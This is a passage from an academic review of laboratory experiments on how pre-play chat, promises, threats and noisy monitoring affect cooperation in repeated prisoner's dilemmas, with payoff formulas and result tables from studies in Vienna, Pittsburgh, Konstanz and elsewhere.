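Andres's subjects played at a discount factor above δ_SPE, where a player who trusts the partner can earn more by cooperating. Below δ_SPE, defecting earns more whatever the player believes about the partner. If talk works only by changing beliefs, even the most convincing promise should then fail to make a listener who cares only about money cooperate.

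The results of two experiments seem to conflict. Talk led most pairs to cooperate in Vienna at a discount factor well below δ_SPE, but it almost completely failed to produce cooperation in groups of four in Pittsburgh, where the discount factor was exactly equal to δ_SPE.

### Players who value cooperation for its own sake

Kartal and Müller (2018), in *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, drop the assumption that players care only about money. Players in their model differ in their taste for cooperation, which their partners cannot observe. In a simple version, a round of mutual cooperation is worth R + θ to a player, where θ is zero for someone who cares only about money. Kartal and Müller (2022) also let players differ in their taste for defection.

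Players still choose between always defecting and a conditional strategy such as grim trigger. If a player is certain of the partner, a taste for cooperation that raises R to R + θ lowers that player's own δ_SPE to (T − R − θ)/(T − P).

The experiment used T = 50, R = 32, P = 25 and S = 12 with δ = 0.5, well below the usual δ_SPE of 0.72. Against a partner who is sure to play grim trigger, a player earns 64 points by doing the same and 75 by defecting. The supergame lasts two rounds on average, so a player needs a θ of 5.5 to make up the 11-point difference.

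A player who doubts their partner needs a stronger taste, because a player who cooperates with a defector loses 13 points. With these payoffs, the earlier inequality becomes θ ≥ 6.5/p − 1.

| Belief p | Taste needed, in points per round |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.91 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 5.5 |

In equilibrium, belief must match the share of people who cooperate. Players whose taste is above some cutoff play grim trigger, and the rest defect. A player at the cutoff is indifferent, given how many others are above it. Lowering the sucker's payoff, S, raises the cutoff and so reduces cooperation. S can therefore matter even below δ_SPE, where a theory based on money alone predicts no cooperation for any S.

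Kartal and Müller model talk by assuming that everyone willing to cooperate says so and that some players who plan to defect refuse to lie. They support the second assumption with earlier experiments in which most messages were truthful, but they do not derive it. A player who admits planning to defect gives up the 25 points they would have earned against a trusting partner.

Talk then raises cooperation in three steps:

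1. Honest defectors don't promise to cooperate, so a partner who does promise is more likely to cooperate than a randomly chosen person.
2. A player at the old cutoff, who was indifferent, now prefers to cooperate after an exchange of promises.
3. The cutoff falls, more people are willing to cooperate, and promises become more reliable still.

Kartal and Müller prove that any positive share of honest defectors raises mutual cooperation. If every defector is honest, cooperators recognise each other perfectly and the cutoff falls to 5.5 points. Talk still works through belief in this model, but belief now determines whether a player can expect something not included in the money payoffs.

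In the model, how much talk should help depends partly on which equilibrium players would reach without it. In one of Kartal and Müller's examples, players value a round of mutual cooperation in this game at anywhere from 32 to 76 points. Solving the cutoff condition gives three equilibria without talk, in which about 75 percent, about 20 percent, or none of the players cooperate. With honest talk, 82 percent are willing to cooperate, so both players are willing in 67 percent of pairs.

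Kartal and Müller compare the most cooperative equilibria with and without talk. In that comparison, talk would raise mutual cooperation only from 57 to 67 percent. If players started from the equilibrium in which 20 percent cooperate, talk would raise mutual cooperation from 4 to 67 percent. But that equilibrium is fragile, because if slightly fewer people cooperated, those near the cutoff would stop too and cooperation would unravel. Adding tastes makes cooperation possible at a low δ, but players still face an equilibrium selection problem.

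### Talk below the threshold in Vienna

The experiment took place at the University of Vienna and used the game least favourable to cooperation from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment. VCEE, the laboratory that hosted it, includes a 2025 version of the study as a working paper in its publication list, *Cooperation and Trust*.

Of the 280 subjects, 74 played without talk and 68 could chat freely before every round. The other 138 also played without talk, but one player moved first in each round and the other saw that move before choosing. Sessions ran for up to 60 supergames, though those with chat completed fewer. The table gives first-round results.

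| | No talk | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, first supergame | 32% | 74% |
| Cooperated, all supergames | 17% | 79% |
| Both cooperated, first supergame | 8% | 62% |
| Both cooperated, all supergames | 4% | 70% |

Cooperation also lasted, with both players cooperating in 66 percent of all rounds with chat and 5 percent without it. Kartal and Müller estimate that 90 percent of subjects without chat played always defect, compared with 6 percent of those with chat. Most subjects who could chat played tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

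Talk that changed only belief, among players who cared only about money, could not have done this.

Two coders who knew the instructions but not the subjects' choices classified each player's messages as cooperative, neutral or defecting. They agreed in 90 percent of cases. The table covers the first round of every supergame and counts each player's choice separately.

| Messages in the pair | Choices | Both players cooperated |
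|---|---|---|
| Both cooperative | 1,768 | 85% |
| One cooperative, one neutral | 294 | 29% |
| Both neutral | 100 | 18% |
| One cooperative, one defecting | 36 | 0% |
| One neutral, one defecting | 26 | 8% |
| Both defecting | 12 | 0% |

After two cooperative messages, 91 percent of players cooperated. After two neutral messages, about half cooperated in the first five supergames, but cooperation fell to zero as players gained experience. This fits the assumption that people who want to cooperate say so, which would make a partner who didn't mention cooperation harder to trust. Part of the difference between rows reflects what players already intended, since those planning to cooperate were presumably more likely to write cooperative messages. The comparison between the two conditions is better evidence that talk itself mattered.

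Cooperating carries little risk when the partner cooperates 91 percent of the time. Kartal and Müller paid 0.7 euro cents per point, so a player facing such a partner needs to value mutual cooperation at only about 4 cents more per round than it pays. Without talk, a player who correctly expected 17 percent of partners to cooperate would have needed to value it at 26 cents more than it pays. Many people may care enough about cooperation to give up 4 cents but not 26.

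### Whether fixed tastes are enough

The version in which players moved in turn gives a separate measure of these tastes. A second mover who has seen the first mover cooperate knows the partner's current move, but would still earn more by defecting. In the first round, 62 percent of second movers cooperated after seeing cooperation, compared with 3 percent after seeing defection. Since nobody had made a promise, many subjects seem to have had a taste for cooperating with a cooperator.

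*Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, by Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi, provides causal evidence that social preferences affect cooperation. They varied whether people with similar social preferences played together, and prosocial groups cooperated substantially more than selfish ones. The gap remained when a higher continuation probability made cooperation attractive to selfish players too.

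But the second movers' behaviour also suggests that fixed tastes cannot explain the whole effect of chat. In Kartal and Müller's model, the players willing to cooperate after perfectly honest talk are those who would cooperate as second movers. If 62 percent of people are of this type, both players should be willing to cooperate in at most 39 percent of pairs. The rate of mutual cooperation with chat was 70 percent.

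The two figures were much closer in the first supergame. In that supergame, 76 percent of second movers cooperated after seeing cooperation, which implies mutual cooperation in 58 percent of pairs that can talk. The actual rate with chat was 62 percent. With experience, second movers became less cooperative, while subjects who could chat became more cooperative.

Kartal and Müller allow for a further effect that could explain this. A player may feel more cooperative towards someone who has proposed cooperation, especially after a conversation that makes the partner less anonymous. A dislike of breaking promises would have a similar effect. In either case, talk would change what players want as well as what they believe.

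Reputation is another possible explanation. The 68 subjects who could chat were divided into six groups and played more than 30 supergames on average, so they must have met the same people several times. If they recognised one another's writing, a subject who defected could have lost cooperation in later supergames, which would make the effective discount factor higher than 0.5.

### Group size without talk in Pittsburgh

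Vespa and colleagues tested whether the minimum belief still predicts cooperation when a player has several partners. Their subjects, undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played in groups of two, four or ten. After each round, players learned only whether all the others in their group had cooperated. Their payoffs depended on that and on their own choices.

Each player earned R = $20 if the whole group cooperated and P = $11 if everyone defected. In the high-temptation games, T was $29 and S was $2, so cooperating always cost $9 in the current round. In the low-temptation games, T was $21 and S was $10, so cooperating cost $1. The discount factor was 0.75, above the δ_SPE of 0.5 in the high-temptation games and 0.1 in the low-temptation games.

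To cooperate in a high-temptation game, a player must believe there is at least a 1/3 chance that all the partners will play grim trigger. If there are three partners who decide independently, and the player thinks each will play it with probability p, the chance that all three do is p³, so p must be at least the cube root of 1/3, or about 0.69. If the player thinks the partners will all make the same choice, a probability of 1/3 for each is enough, whatever the size of the group.

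Vespa and colleagues chose the games to distinguish between these two possibilities. The table shows cooperation in the last five of 20 supergames and the minimum belief, calculated for independent partners.

| Group size | Cost of cooperating | Minimum belief about each partner | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% |
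| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 36% | 18% |

When the cost was $9, increasing the group from two to four almost eliminated cooperation. This rules out the idea that subjects treated their partners as a single person. In later rounds, the two games with a minimum belief of 0.33 produced similar results, although they differed in group size and temptation.

The measure did worse in the first round, where subjects cooperated far more when cooperating cost only $1. Perhaps they thought it was worth trying for $1 even if it would probably fail. The low-temptation games also had more unconditional cooperators, so some of the difference may come from concern for others.

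Subjects also adjusted when the group size changed halfway through a session. When groups shrank from four to two, first-round cooperation immediately rose from 18 to 60 percent. When groups grew from two to four, cooperation stayed high at first but fell to 17 percent by the final supergame. Subjects seem to have remained optimistic from the smaller groups until they gained experience in the larger ones.

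In a further test, a group of four needed only two cooperators to succeed. Cooperating then helps a player only if exactly one other person cooperates, because the group fails if nobody else does and succeeds anyway if two or more do. No belief about independent partners makes grim trigger worthwhile in this game. These groups succeeded in 26 percent of rounds, compared with 36 percent for pairs, even though pairs also needed two cooperators and had only two people. The minimum belief predicts that difference. It also predicts that groups needing all four members to cooperate would do better than groups needing two, which is wrong, since the groups needing all four never succeeded in the late supergames.

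In an earlier version of the study, Vespa and colleagues found that a pricing algorithm of a kind firms use, which learned only from past experience, cooperated in roughly the same games as people did. Cooperation can therefore vary with the minimum belief even when no one reasons about a partner's intentions, so the results without talk are weaker evidence that belief is the cause. Talk changes what players can know about each other without changing the payoffs.

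### Chat in groups of four

Vespa and colleagues added talk to the game with the least cooperation, in which four players each gave up $9 by cooperating. Groups played ten supergames in silence, then ten more in which they could chat freely before the first round. The table gives results for the last five supergames.

| | No chat, δ = 0.75 | Chat, δ = 0.75 | Chat, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in first round | 3.5% | 98.8% | 30.0% |
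| Cooperated in later rounds | 0.6% | 80.6% | 4.4% |

At δ = 0.75, chat took subjects from almost universal defection to almost universal cooperation (95 percent in the first round, according to the paper's introduction). Vespa and colleagues conclude that the minimum belief becomes redundant once players can talk openly. It is then no longer a useful way to predict cooperation from the payoffs alone. But the result does not contradict the formula for the minimum belief, because this threshold is still 0.69 for each partner after chat, and subjects who expected 98.8 percent of others to cooperate would be far above it.

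The third column of their study comes closest to testing talk below the threshold. At δ = 0.5, which is exactly δ_SPE, a player who is certain that all three partners will play grim trigger expects $40 from either cooperating or defecting. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, but the slightest doubt about the partners, or even a small chance of a mistake, makes defection better.

Chat apparently persuaded some people to try cooperating, since 30 percent did so in the first round, but very little cooperation lasted. In the first version of the paper, Vespa and colleagues inferred that talk matters only when there are clear incentives to cooperate. They had included the δ = 0.5 condition partly to check that chat was not working by some other route, such as making people care more about each other. They reasoned that such an effect should have appeared at δ = 0.5 too.

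The Vienna results count against that inference as a general rule. Both experiments used δ = 0.5, but players had a stronger monetary reason to defect in Vienna. Cheating a partner who was sure to cooperate gained 11 points there, while cheating three such partners in Pittsburgh gained nothing. The equilibrium condition therefore predicts less cooperation in Vienna, but it was higher there.

### Why talk worked in one experiment and failed in the other

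Group size is probably the most important difference. Suppose one person in ten cares only about money and will lie about it. A player then has a 10 percent chance of meeting such a person in a pair, but a 27 percent chance of meeting at least one in a group of four, where a single defector ruins the round for everyone else. Talk also helps cooperators less in a larger group. Two cooperative people in a pair can cooperate once they have found each other, but three in a group of four cannot if the fourth admits to planning to defect.

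Subjects who doubted their partners risked more money by cooperating in Vespa and colleagues' Pittsburgh experiment than in Kartal and Müller's. Kartal and Müller paid for every round, so cooperating with a defector cost about 9 euro cents. Vespa and colleagues paid only for the last round of one randomly chosen supergame in each half of the session. At δ = 0.5, each round a group reached had a 1 in 20 chance of being paid, so a $9 loss cost 45 cents on average.

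Kartal and Müller's model can combine these two differences. The table shows how much extra value, in cents per round, a player must place on mutual cooperation for grim trigger to be worthwhile, assuming partners decide independently.

| Chance that each partner cooperates | Pair in Vienna (euro cents) | Group of four in Pittsburgh, δ = 0.5 (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 4 |
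| 0.9 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 21 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 82 |

When partners are very reliable, cooperation requires no more goodwill in Pittsburgh's groups of four than in Vienna's pairs. As subjects grow less sure of their partners, the goodwill required rises steeply in groups of four but hardly at all in pairs. If a few people in a group defect, others who would have cooperated have reason to stop, and members of the next group have more reason to expect defection. Goodwill as strong as that in Vienna could therefore sustain cooperation in pairs and still fail to sustain it in larger groups at δ_SPE, so the failure in Pittsburgh does not show that subjects there cared only about money.

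The timing of talk is less likely to explain the difference in the first round. Subjects in Vienna could chat before every round and those in Pittsburgh only before the first, so both groups had talked once when they made their first choice. In that round, 79 percent cooperated in Vienna and 30 percent in Pittsburgh. Still, expecting to talk again may have made some subjects in Vienna more willing to cooperate at the start, since if they defected they would have to face the partner they had cheated.

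Once a pair had started to cooperate, the partners seem to have relied mainly on each other's actions, even though they could chat before every round. Kartal and Müller allowed this because they thought it would make goodwill easier to maintain. In later rounds, a partner's cooperation in the previous round raised the probability of cooperating by about 65 percentage points, more than any combination of messages did. Neutral messages also became more common as a supergame went on.

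Subjects in Pittsburgh had also played ten supergames in silence before they could talk, and many may have learned to expect defection. That cannot be the whole explanation, because at δ = 0.75 chat almost completely overcame the same kind of history. But a bad history could do more harm at δ = 0.5, where players who care only about money will cooperate only if they are certain their partners will too.

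Talk can help larger groups more than pairs. In a 2012 experiment, *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann compared markets with different numbers of sellers. Talk raised profits at every group size, but medium-sized groups gained most. Pairs often keep prices high without talking, so they have less to gain, while large groups have trouble coordinating even when they can talk. The groups of four in Pittsburgh fit this pattern at δ = 0.75. Without talk they cooperated far less than pairs did, so chat could add 95 percentage points to their first-round cooperation. Pairs playing for the same payoffs already cooperated half the time without talk, so they could have gained at most 50 points.

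## When messages are sent, what they can say, and how well actions are observed

The Pittsburgh and Vienna experiments differed in too many ways to show the effect of the timing of talk. Timing should matter most when players cannot be sure what their partner did, because an apparent defection can then upset an agreement that both have kept.

### One conversation or many

In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) had 458 subjects at the University of Konstanz play seven supergames each, with δ = 0.8. One group could not talk, a second could chat for two minutes before the first round, and a third could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round.

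The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, but they depended on a signal of the partner's action that was wrong one time in ten. Subjects played under one of three forms of monitoring:

- With perfect monitoring, players saw the partner's action as well as both signals.
- With public monitoring, they saw both signals but not the partner's action.
- With private monitoring, they saw only the signal about the partner, so they did not know how their own action had looked.

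Averaging over the errors gives payoffs of T = 35, R = 27, P = 19 and S = 3. With perfect monitoring, these payoffs give δ_SPE = 0.5 and δ_RD = 0.75. The table gives cooperation in the last three supergames. Its last two columns show how many percentage points cooperation fell between the first round and the eleventh.

| Monitoring | First round, no talk | First round, pre-play talk | First round, talk every round | Fall, pre-play talk | Fall, talk every round |
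|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 38% | 98% | 100% | 9 | 0 |
| Public | 28% | 92% | 97% | 36 | 13 |
| Private | 43% | 96% | 98% | 36 | 12 |

One conversation led nearly everyone to start by cooperating under all three kinds of monitoring. Over all rounds of these supergames, it raised cooperation by 66 percentage points with perfect monitoring, 44 with public and 54 with private. But cooperation lasted much better when players could see each other's actions.

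Accounts of the experiment differ on whether talk after the first exchange helped with perfect monitoring. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), which adapted the design for AI partners, says that talking every round raised cooperation further. The published version of *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) concludes that one exchange is enough for high and stable cooperation.

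The 2018 results support both statements, but for different stages of the session. When subjects could see each other's actions, those who could talk every round cooperated more than those with only pre-play talk, both over all seven supergames (p < 0.01) and over the last three (p = 0.02). By the last supergame, both groups cooperated at the same rate. Subjects with only pre-play talk apparently took longer to learn. According to the strategy estimates, about a quarter of them always defected in the first three supergames, but none did in the last three. With public or private monitoring, the gap between the groups remained to the end.

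### Why noise wears an agreement down

Suppose two players use grim trigger but can react only to public signals. When both cooperate, both signals are correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so a false signal triggers punishment in about one round in five. At δ = 0.8, the pair can expect to cooperate for 1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.81), or about 2.8, rounds, compared with five if the signals were always correct.

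Noise therefore raises the discount factor a player needs at any belief. Compared with earning P throughout, a player gains 8 points from each round of mutual cooperation, gains 16 by defecting on a cooperator and loses 16 by cooperating with a defector. With perfect monitoring, grim trigger is the better reply when

8p/(1 − δ) ≥ 16, or δ ≥ 1 − p/2.

With public signals, mutual cooperation survives each round with probability 0.81. If one player defects, the other carries on only if the defection looks like cooperation and the other signal is correct, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The condition becomes

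8p/(1 − 0.81δ) ≥ 16/(1 − 0.09δ), or δ ≥ (2 − p)/(1.62 − 0.09p).

| Belief p | Required δ, perfect monitoring | Required δ, public monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Andres assigns a belief of 0.9 to players who have talked. If talk raises belief from 0.5 to that level, it lowers the required discount factor by 0.20 with perfect monitoring and by 0.24 with public monitoring, so noise does not stop pre-play talk from working at the start. At δ = 0.8, the minimum belief needed for cooperation is 0.40 with perfect monitoring and 0.76 with public monitoring, and most subjects seem to have been more than 76% confident after talking.

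The formula predicts behavior less well without talk. When subjects could not communicate, Dvorak and Fehrler found no difference in cooperation between the forms of monitoring, even though the minimum belief was almost twice as high under one form as under another, which should have discouraged cooperation.

Cooperation probably declined because pairs had not agreed what to do after a bad signal. Almost every pair proposed mutual cooperation, but hardly anyone went further. At most 4 percent of subjects threatened punishment, openly or by implication, in a pre-play chat (Dvorak and Fehrler 2024, online appendix). This omission did no harm under perfect monitoring, because two players who kept their word had no defection to react to. With noisy signals, however, a pair that cooperates for five rounds has a 65 percent chance of at least one bad signal.

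The next table shows how often subjects cooperated after a signal that the partner had defected, again in the last three supergames.

| | No talk | Pre-play talk | Talk every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, after cooperating themselves | 43% | 68% | 79% |
| Private, after cooperating themselves | 43% | 59% | 73% |
| Public, after defecting themselves | 8% | 14% | 34% |
| Private, after defecting themselves | 4% | 7% | 37% |

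Pre-play talk made subjects more willing to overlook one bad signal, but once they had started defecting, they rarely returned to cooperation unless they could talk again.

After the first bad signal, subjects who could talk exchanged information about signals, actions or payoffs in about two thirds of cases, roughly twice as often as when all had gone well. They did not negotiate punishments. Nearly a fifth expressed disappointment. Accusations of cheating were less common, at 5 percent with public signals and 14 percent with private ones.

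Players' messages about their past actions were partly credible. With public signals, in 30 percent of cases where a cooperator's action had looked like a defection, the cooperator told the partner that they had cooperated. Defectors falsely claimed this 3 percent of the time. With private signals, the figures were 30 and 8 percent. Claims to have cooperated were true in 83 percent of cases with public signals and 61 percent with private ones, although these rates imply that only about three in ten bad signals came from a cooperator. Later talk can therefore restore a player's belief in the partner after noise has weakened it, and so lower the discount factor the player needs to keep cooperating.

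With private signals, repeated talk can also create cooperative equilibria that are simpler and more stable than any possible without it. Dvorak and Fehrler construct one for the payoffs in their experiment, in which players report their signals and the reports determine who is punished. For players to report truthfully, the punishment must leave them equally well off whether they report a defection or cooperation. Their subjects often reported signals truthfully but did not coordinate on anything this complex.

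### One-word statements of intent

Arechar and colleagues allowed much less talk. Their 312 subjects in Nottingham played with δ = 0.875, and the computer reversed one in eight of the actions they chose. In the conditions with talk, subjects picked an action each round and, on the same screen, sent either "I chose A" or "I chose B". They could therefore use a message to excuse an accidental defection, but not to influence their partner's move in that round.

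The two games both had P = 0 and S = −2. The high-return game had T = 4 and R = 2, and the low-return game had T = 3 and R = 1. The thresholds in the table come from applying the public-signal calculation to these payoffs and this error rate.

| | High return | Low return |
|---|---|---|
| δ needed for mutual grim trigger, intentions hidden | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| δ needed for mutual grim trigger, intentions known | 0.50 | 0.67 |
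| First-round cooperation, no messages | 47% | 39% |
| First-round cooperation, messages | 60% | 28% |
| Cooperation in all rounds, no messages | 33% | 25% |
| Cooperation in all rounds, messages | 44% | 21% |

If all players told the truth and expected others to do the same, they would learn each other's intentions from their messages. In the low-return game, this would lower the required discount factor from 0.91, which is above the actual δ, to 0.67, which is below it. Honest talk could therefore have made cooperation an equilibrium when it otherwise was not.

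In the low-return game, subjects lied more often, and cooperation was lower with messages than without. Arechar and colleagues suggest that talk may have made players more suspicious of one another. In the high-return game, where grim trigger was an equilibrium even when intentions were hidden, most messages were honest and cooperation rose. Claiming good intentions seems to have helped only where players already had a selfish reason to cooperate.

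The harm in the low-return game is less certain than the benefit in the high-return one, because the overall difference was only four points and each condition had three sessions. Talk can also raise cooperation where selfish players would not cooperate, as free chat did in Vienna at a discount factor well below δ_SPE. One-word messages, by contrast, give players little chance to make a promise or get to know each other.

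### Promises and threats

Cartel members often say what they will do if someone cheats. In a document that the European Commission cited in a 1985 case, the sales organisation of Finland's wood pulp producers promised to respect a Spanish rival's dominance in Spain if the rival raised its prices elsewhere, and threatened to reconsider if it did not. Cooper and Kühn (2014) begin *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* with this document and examine what players need to say for collusion to work.

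Their game has two periods. In the first, each player chooses a low, medium or high price. If both choose high, each earns 60. If one chooses medium while the other chooses high, the first earns 114 and the other loses 24. The second period represents the future of a longer relationship, and players who make the same choice earn 30 each for low, 90 for medium or 120 for high.

Two players who choose high throughout earn 180 each. A player who undercuts in the first period earns 114 + 30 = 144 if both then choose low, but 114 + 90 = 204 if both then choose medium, so undercutting is unprofitable only under the harshest punishment, in which both choose low.

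Subjects played this game ten times without talk, with changing partners, and by the tenth only 4 percent chose the high price in the first period. They then played up to ten more times under one of several communication rules. When subjects could only make statements about first-period prices, collusion rose briefly and then the high price almost disappeared. When they could chat freely before the game, collusion rose at once, declined for several rounds and then recovered, until 72 percent chose the high price in the last round.

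Another group used a form to state first-period prices and what should follow if the players did or did not choose them. Collusion collapsed in this group too, and only 12 percent chose the high price in the last round. The form allowed subjects to threaten the harshest punishment, but those who made threats usually chose punishments too mild to deter cheating.

In the chats, subjects who sent a threat harsh enough to deter cheating were 40 percent less likely to cheat on an agreement, and those who received one were 26 percent less likely. Subjects who promised to be trustworthy were 19 percent less likely to cheat, but their promises did not make their partners more honest. Since subjects chose what to write, some of these differences may reflect the kind of person who makes threats.

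Threats matter for the required discount factor because a promise without a threat may convince the listener that the partner will cooperate, but not that the partner will retaliate if the listener defects. A listener who expects no retaliation gains by defecting, so the promise could even raise the discount factor the listener needs to cooperate.

Yet subjects in Konstanz almost never made threats, and with perfect monitoring they cooperated anyway. The results may differ because people who are cheated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma stop cooperating by default, which already punishes the cheater. Cooper and Kühn deliberately made medium the safest choice in their second period, so players who wanted an effective punishment had to agree on a less obvious choice.

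### Talking after a defection

Players who agree on a threat before the game may abandon it if they can talk again after a defection. In the running example at δ = 0.75, grim trigger gives the players 320 points each after a defection, while starting afresh would give them 360 each, so both have reason to forgive. But a player who foresees this earns 100 + 0.75 × 360 = 370 by defecting first, against 360 by cooperating, so expecting forgiveness removes the incentive to cooperate.

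In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin formalised the problem of renegotiation with a condition called weak renegotiation-proofness. It rules out an equilibrium if, at some point in the game, both players would do better by switching to what the equilibrium prescribes at another point. Grim trigger fails this condition at every discount factor, because both players prefer its cooperative phase to its punishment phase.

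Cooperation can survive if the player who was cheated profits from the punishment. Suppose that a defector has to cooperate for one round while the partner defects, after which both cooperate again. The partner then earns 370 points by carrying out the punishment and 360 by forgiving at once, and so has no wish to renegotiate. For the defector to accept the penalty, S followed by R in every later round must be worth at least as much as P for ever:

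S + δR/(1 − δ) ≥ P/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

The penalty must also deter the original defection, which requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). When S = 70, both conditions give 0.5, the same as δ_SPE. In the riskier game, where S = 0, the defector accepts the penalty only if δ is at least 0.89. With this punishment, the chance to talk again would raise the discount factor needed for equilibrium from 0.5 to 0.89 in the riskier game and leave it unchanged in the other.

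The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2012, Ola Andersson and Erik Wengström found some support for the theory in a two-stage game with structured messages. According to Dvorak and Fehrler's summary of the results, pre-play messages worked better when players could not renegotiate between the stages, and cooperation was slightly lower when players could talk repeatedly.

Cooper and Kühn let one group chat both before the game and between the periods. Collusion was more common in this group than in any other, and it never declined. In theory, it should have disappeared. Both players always do best by choosing high in the second period, so if they can talk again, they should forgive any cheating.

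As the theory predicted, players tried to avoid punishing each other. They had some success, and cheats lost less money than in any other condition with talk. But players also used the second conversation to reproach those who had cheated them, often and enthusiastically. Cooper and Kühn argue that these reproaches replaced the missing financial punishment. If so, talk after a defection can sustain cooperation by making cheating unpleasant, an effect that a formula based on money leaves out.

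Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment is a weaker test. With perfect monitoring, the one-round penalty works in their game at any δ above 0.67, so the theory does not predict that repeated talk will destroy cooperation at δ = 0.8. Their subjects also behaved quite differently from Cooper and Kühn's. Coders found almost no renegotiation or verbal punishment in the chats, perhaps because players who see a bad signal cannot be sure that anyone has cheated.

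### Public statements among strangers

*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2011) studies cooperation among players who cannot identify each other. Subjects at Purdue University played in groups of four and were paired at random within the group every round. They could see how many people had cooperated in the past, but not who they were. The payoffs were T = 30, R = 25, P = 10 and S = 5, with δ = 0.95.

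In the conditions with structured messages, each subject could tell the whole group that they intended to cooperate or defect, or choose "not sure". One condition allowed an announcement every round. Another allowed one every four rounds, with three chances to revise it. In a third, which Camera and colleagues called a pledge, any member could pay one point to have the computer check actions against announcements, and everyone whose action did not match lost ten points. In a final condition, subjects could chat freely every four rounds.

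| | Cooperated in first round |
|---|---|
| No communication | 70.5% |
| Announcement every round | 78% |
| Announcements with revision | 76.5% |
| Pledge | 65% |
| Free chat | 100% |

Over all rounds, simple comparisons between groups showed no significant gain from any kind of structured message. Free chat produced almost complete cooperation, though only 20 subjects took part in that condition.

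A high required discount factor cannot explain why the structured messages failed, because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in this game at any δ above 0.25. At δ = 0.95, a player choosing between grim trigger and always defect should cooperate if there is even a 2 percent chance that all three others will play grim trigger. Most subjects started by cooperating, but without communication all four members cooperated in only 29 percent of rounds. The difficulty was keeping all four members cooperating, and lowering the threshold for starting to cooperate would not have solved it.

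Announcements partly predicted what subjects did. When subjects could make an announcement every round, those who announced cooperation cooperated 64 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for those who announced defection. Even when all four group members had announced cooperation, 22 percent of choices were defections. Some subjects used announcements to coordinate, and others used them to exploit people who believed them.

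Pledges made promises more reliable. Subjects who pledged to cooperate did so 89 percent of the time. But subjects pledged cooperation on only 32 percent of occasions, compared with 61 percent for the free announcements, and those who stayed neutral cooperated 37 percent of the time. A subject saw all three others pledge cooperation only 5 percent of the time. Making promises costly to break can thus strengthen the belief that people who promise will cooperate, while giving a group more reason to doubt everyone else.

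The evidence that pledges reduced cooperation is not strong. A regression on individual choices estimates a reduction of 26 percentage points, but average cooperation per group was not significantly lower than without communication. Full cooperation by all four members was less common with pledges than in any other condition, but only at the 10 percent significance level. Each structured condition had only two sessions. Camera and colleagues ran the sessions without communication in 2005 and the pledge sessions in 2007.

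The form of the pledge may also have discouraged subjects from making one. They could pledge to cooperate for four rounds whatever others did, but they could not pledge to play grim trigger, so a subject who pledged and then punished a defector risked the ten-point fine.

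## Whether talk works through belief or through promises and preferences

In Camera and colleagues' study, anyone who broke a pledge could be fined ten points. Some people may act as if they would be fined for breaking a promise even when nobody can fine them. Talk could then make them cooperate without making them more confident in their partner, which would contradict the third premise, that talk raises cooperation by changing belief.

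### How the explanations change the formula

A change in belief can lower a player's threshold, δ*(p), towards δ_SPE but never below it. A cost of breaking promises lowers δ_SPE itself. Suppose a player has promised to play grim trigger and would suffer a one-off cost, worth k points, for breaking the promise. If the partner is certain to play grim trigger, keeping the promise is worthwhile when

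R/(1 − δ) ≥ T − k + δP/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − k − R)/(T − k − P).

The disutility of breaking a promise, k, has the same effect as lowering T by k. In Kartal and Müller's Vienna experiment, where T = 50, R = 32, P = 25 and δ = 0.5, a player who is sure the partner will cooperate gains 11 points overall by defecting. To keep such a player cooperating, k must be at least 11 points, or about 8 euro cents. If k is 18 points, the gap between T and R, the player would keep the promise even in a single round.

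*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) proposes a theory of guilt aversion, in which people feel guilty when they leave others with less than those others expected. Let τ be the probability that the player thinks the partner assigned to the player cooperating. If the player defects while the partner cooperates, the partner gets τ(R − S) points less than the player thinks they expected. The player's guilt is γ times that shortfall, where γ measures sensitivity to guilt. A promise increases the guilt from defecting if the player thinks the partner believed it.

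People may also come to like a partner they have talked to, and might then value each point the partner earns as much as α points of their own. The table gives the threshold under each explanation for a player who is certain the partner will play grim trigger, and it counts guilt only for the first round.

| What talk changes | Threshold | Needed to cooperate in Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| Belief only | (T − R)/(T − P) | Impossible |
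| Cost k of breaking a promise | (T − k − R)/(T − k − P) | k ≥ 11 |
| Guilt | The same, with k = γτ(R − S) | γτ ≥ 0.55 |
| Weight α on the partner's earnings | [T − R − α(R − S)]/[T − P − α(P − S)] | α ≥ 0.41 |

Above δ_SPE, the explanations are much harder to tell apart. In Andres's riskier game, with S = 0 and δ = 0.75, a player with belief p who has promised to cooperate should do so if k ≥ 80 − 100p, where k is how bad breaking the promise feels, measured in points. Each extra percentage point of belief therefore lowers the required k by one point. A player with a belief of 0.8 should cooperate even if breaking the promise wouldn't bother them. A player whose belief stays at 0.5 after talking will still cooperate if breaking the promise feels as bad as losing 30 points, or about 17 cents.

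Andres's comparison between S = 70 and S = 0 cannot separate the two explanations either. A player who keeps a promise while doubting the partner still loses more from meeting a defector when S is lower. An effect of S after talk is therefore consistent with players cooperating because they had less doubt than before or because they had given their word.

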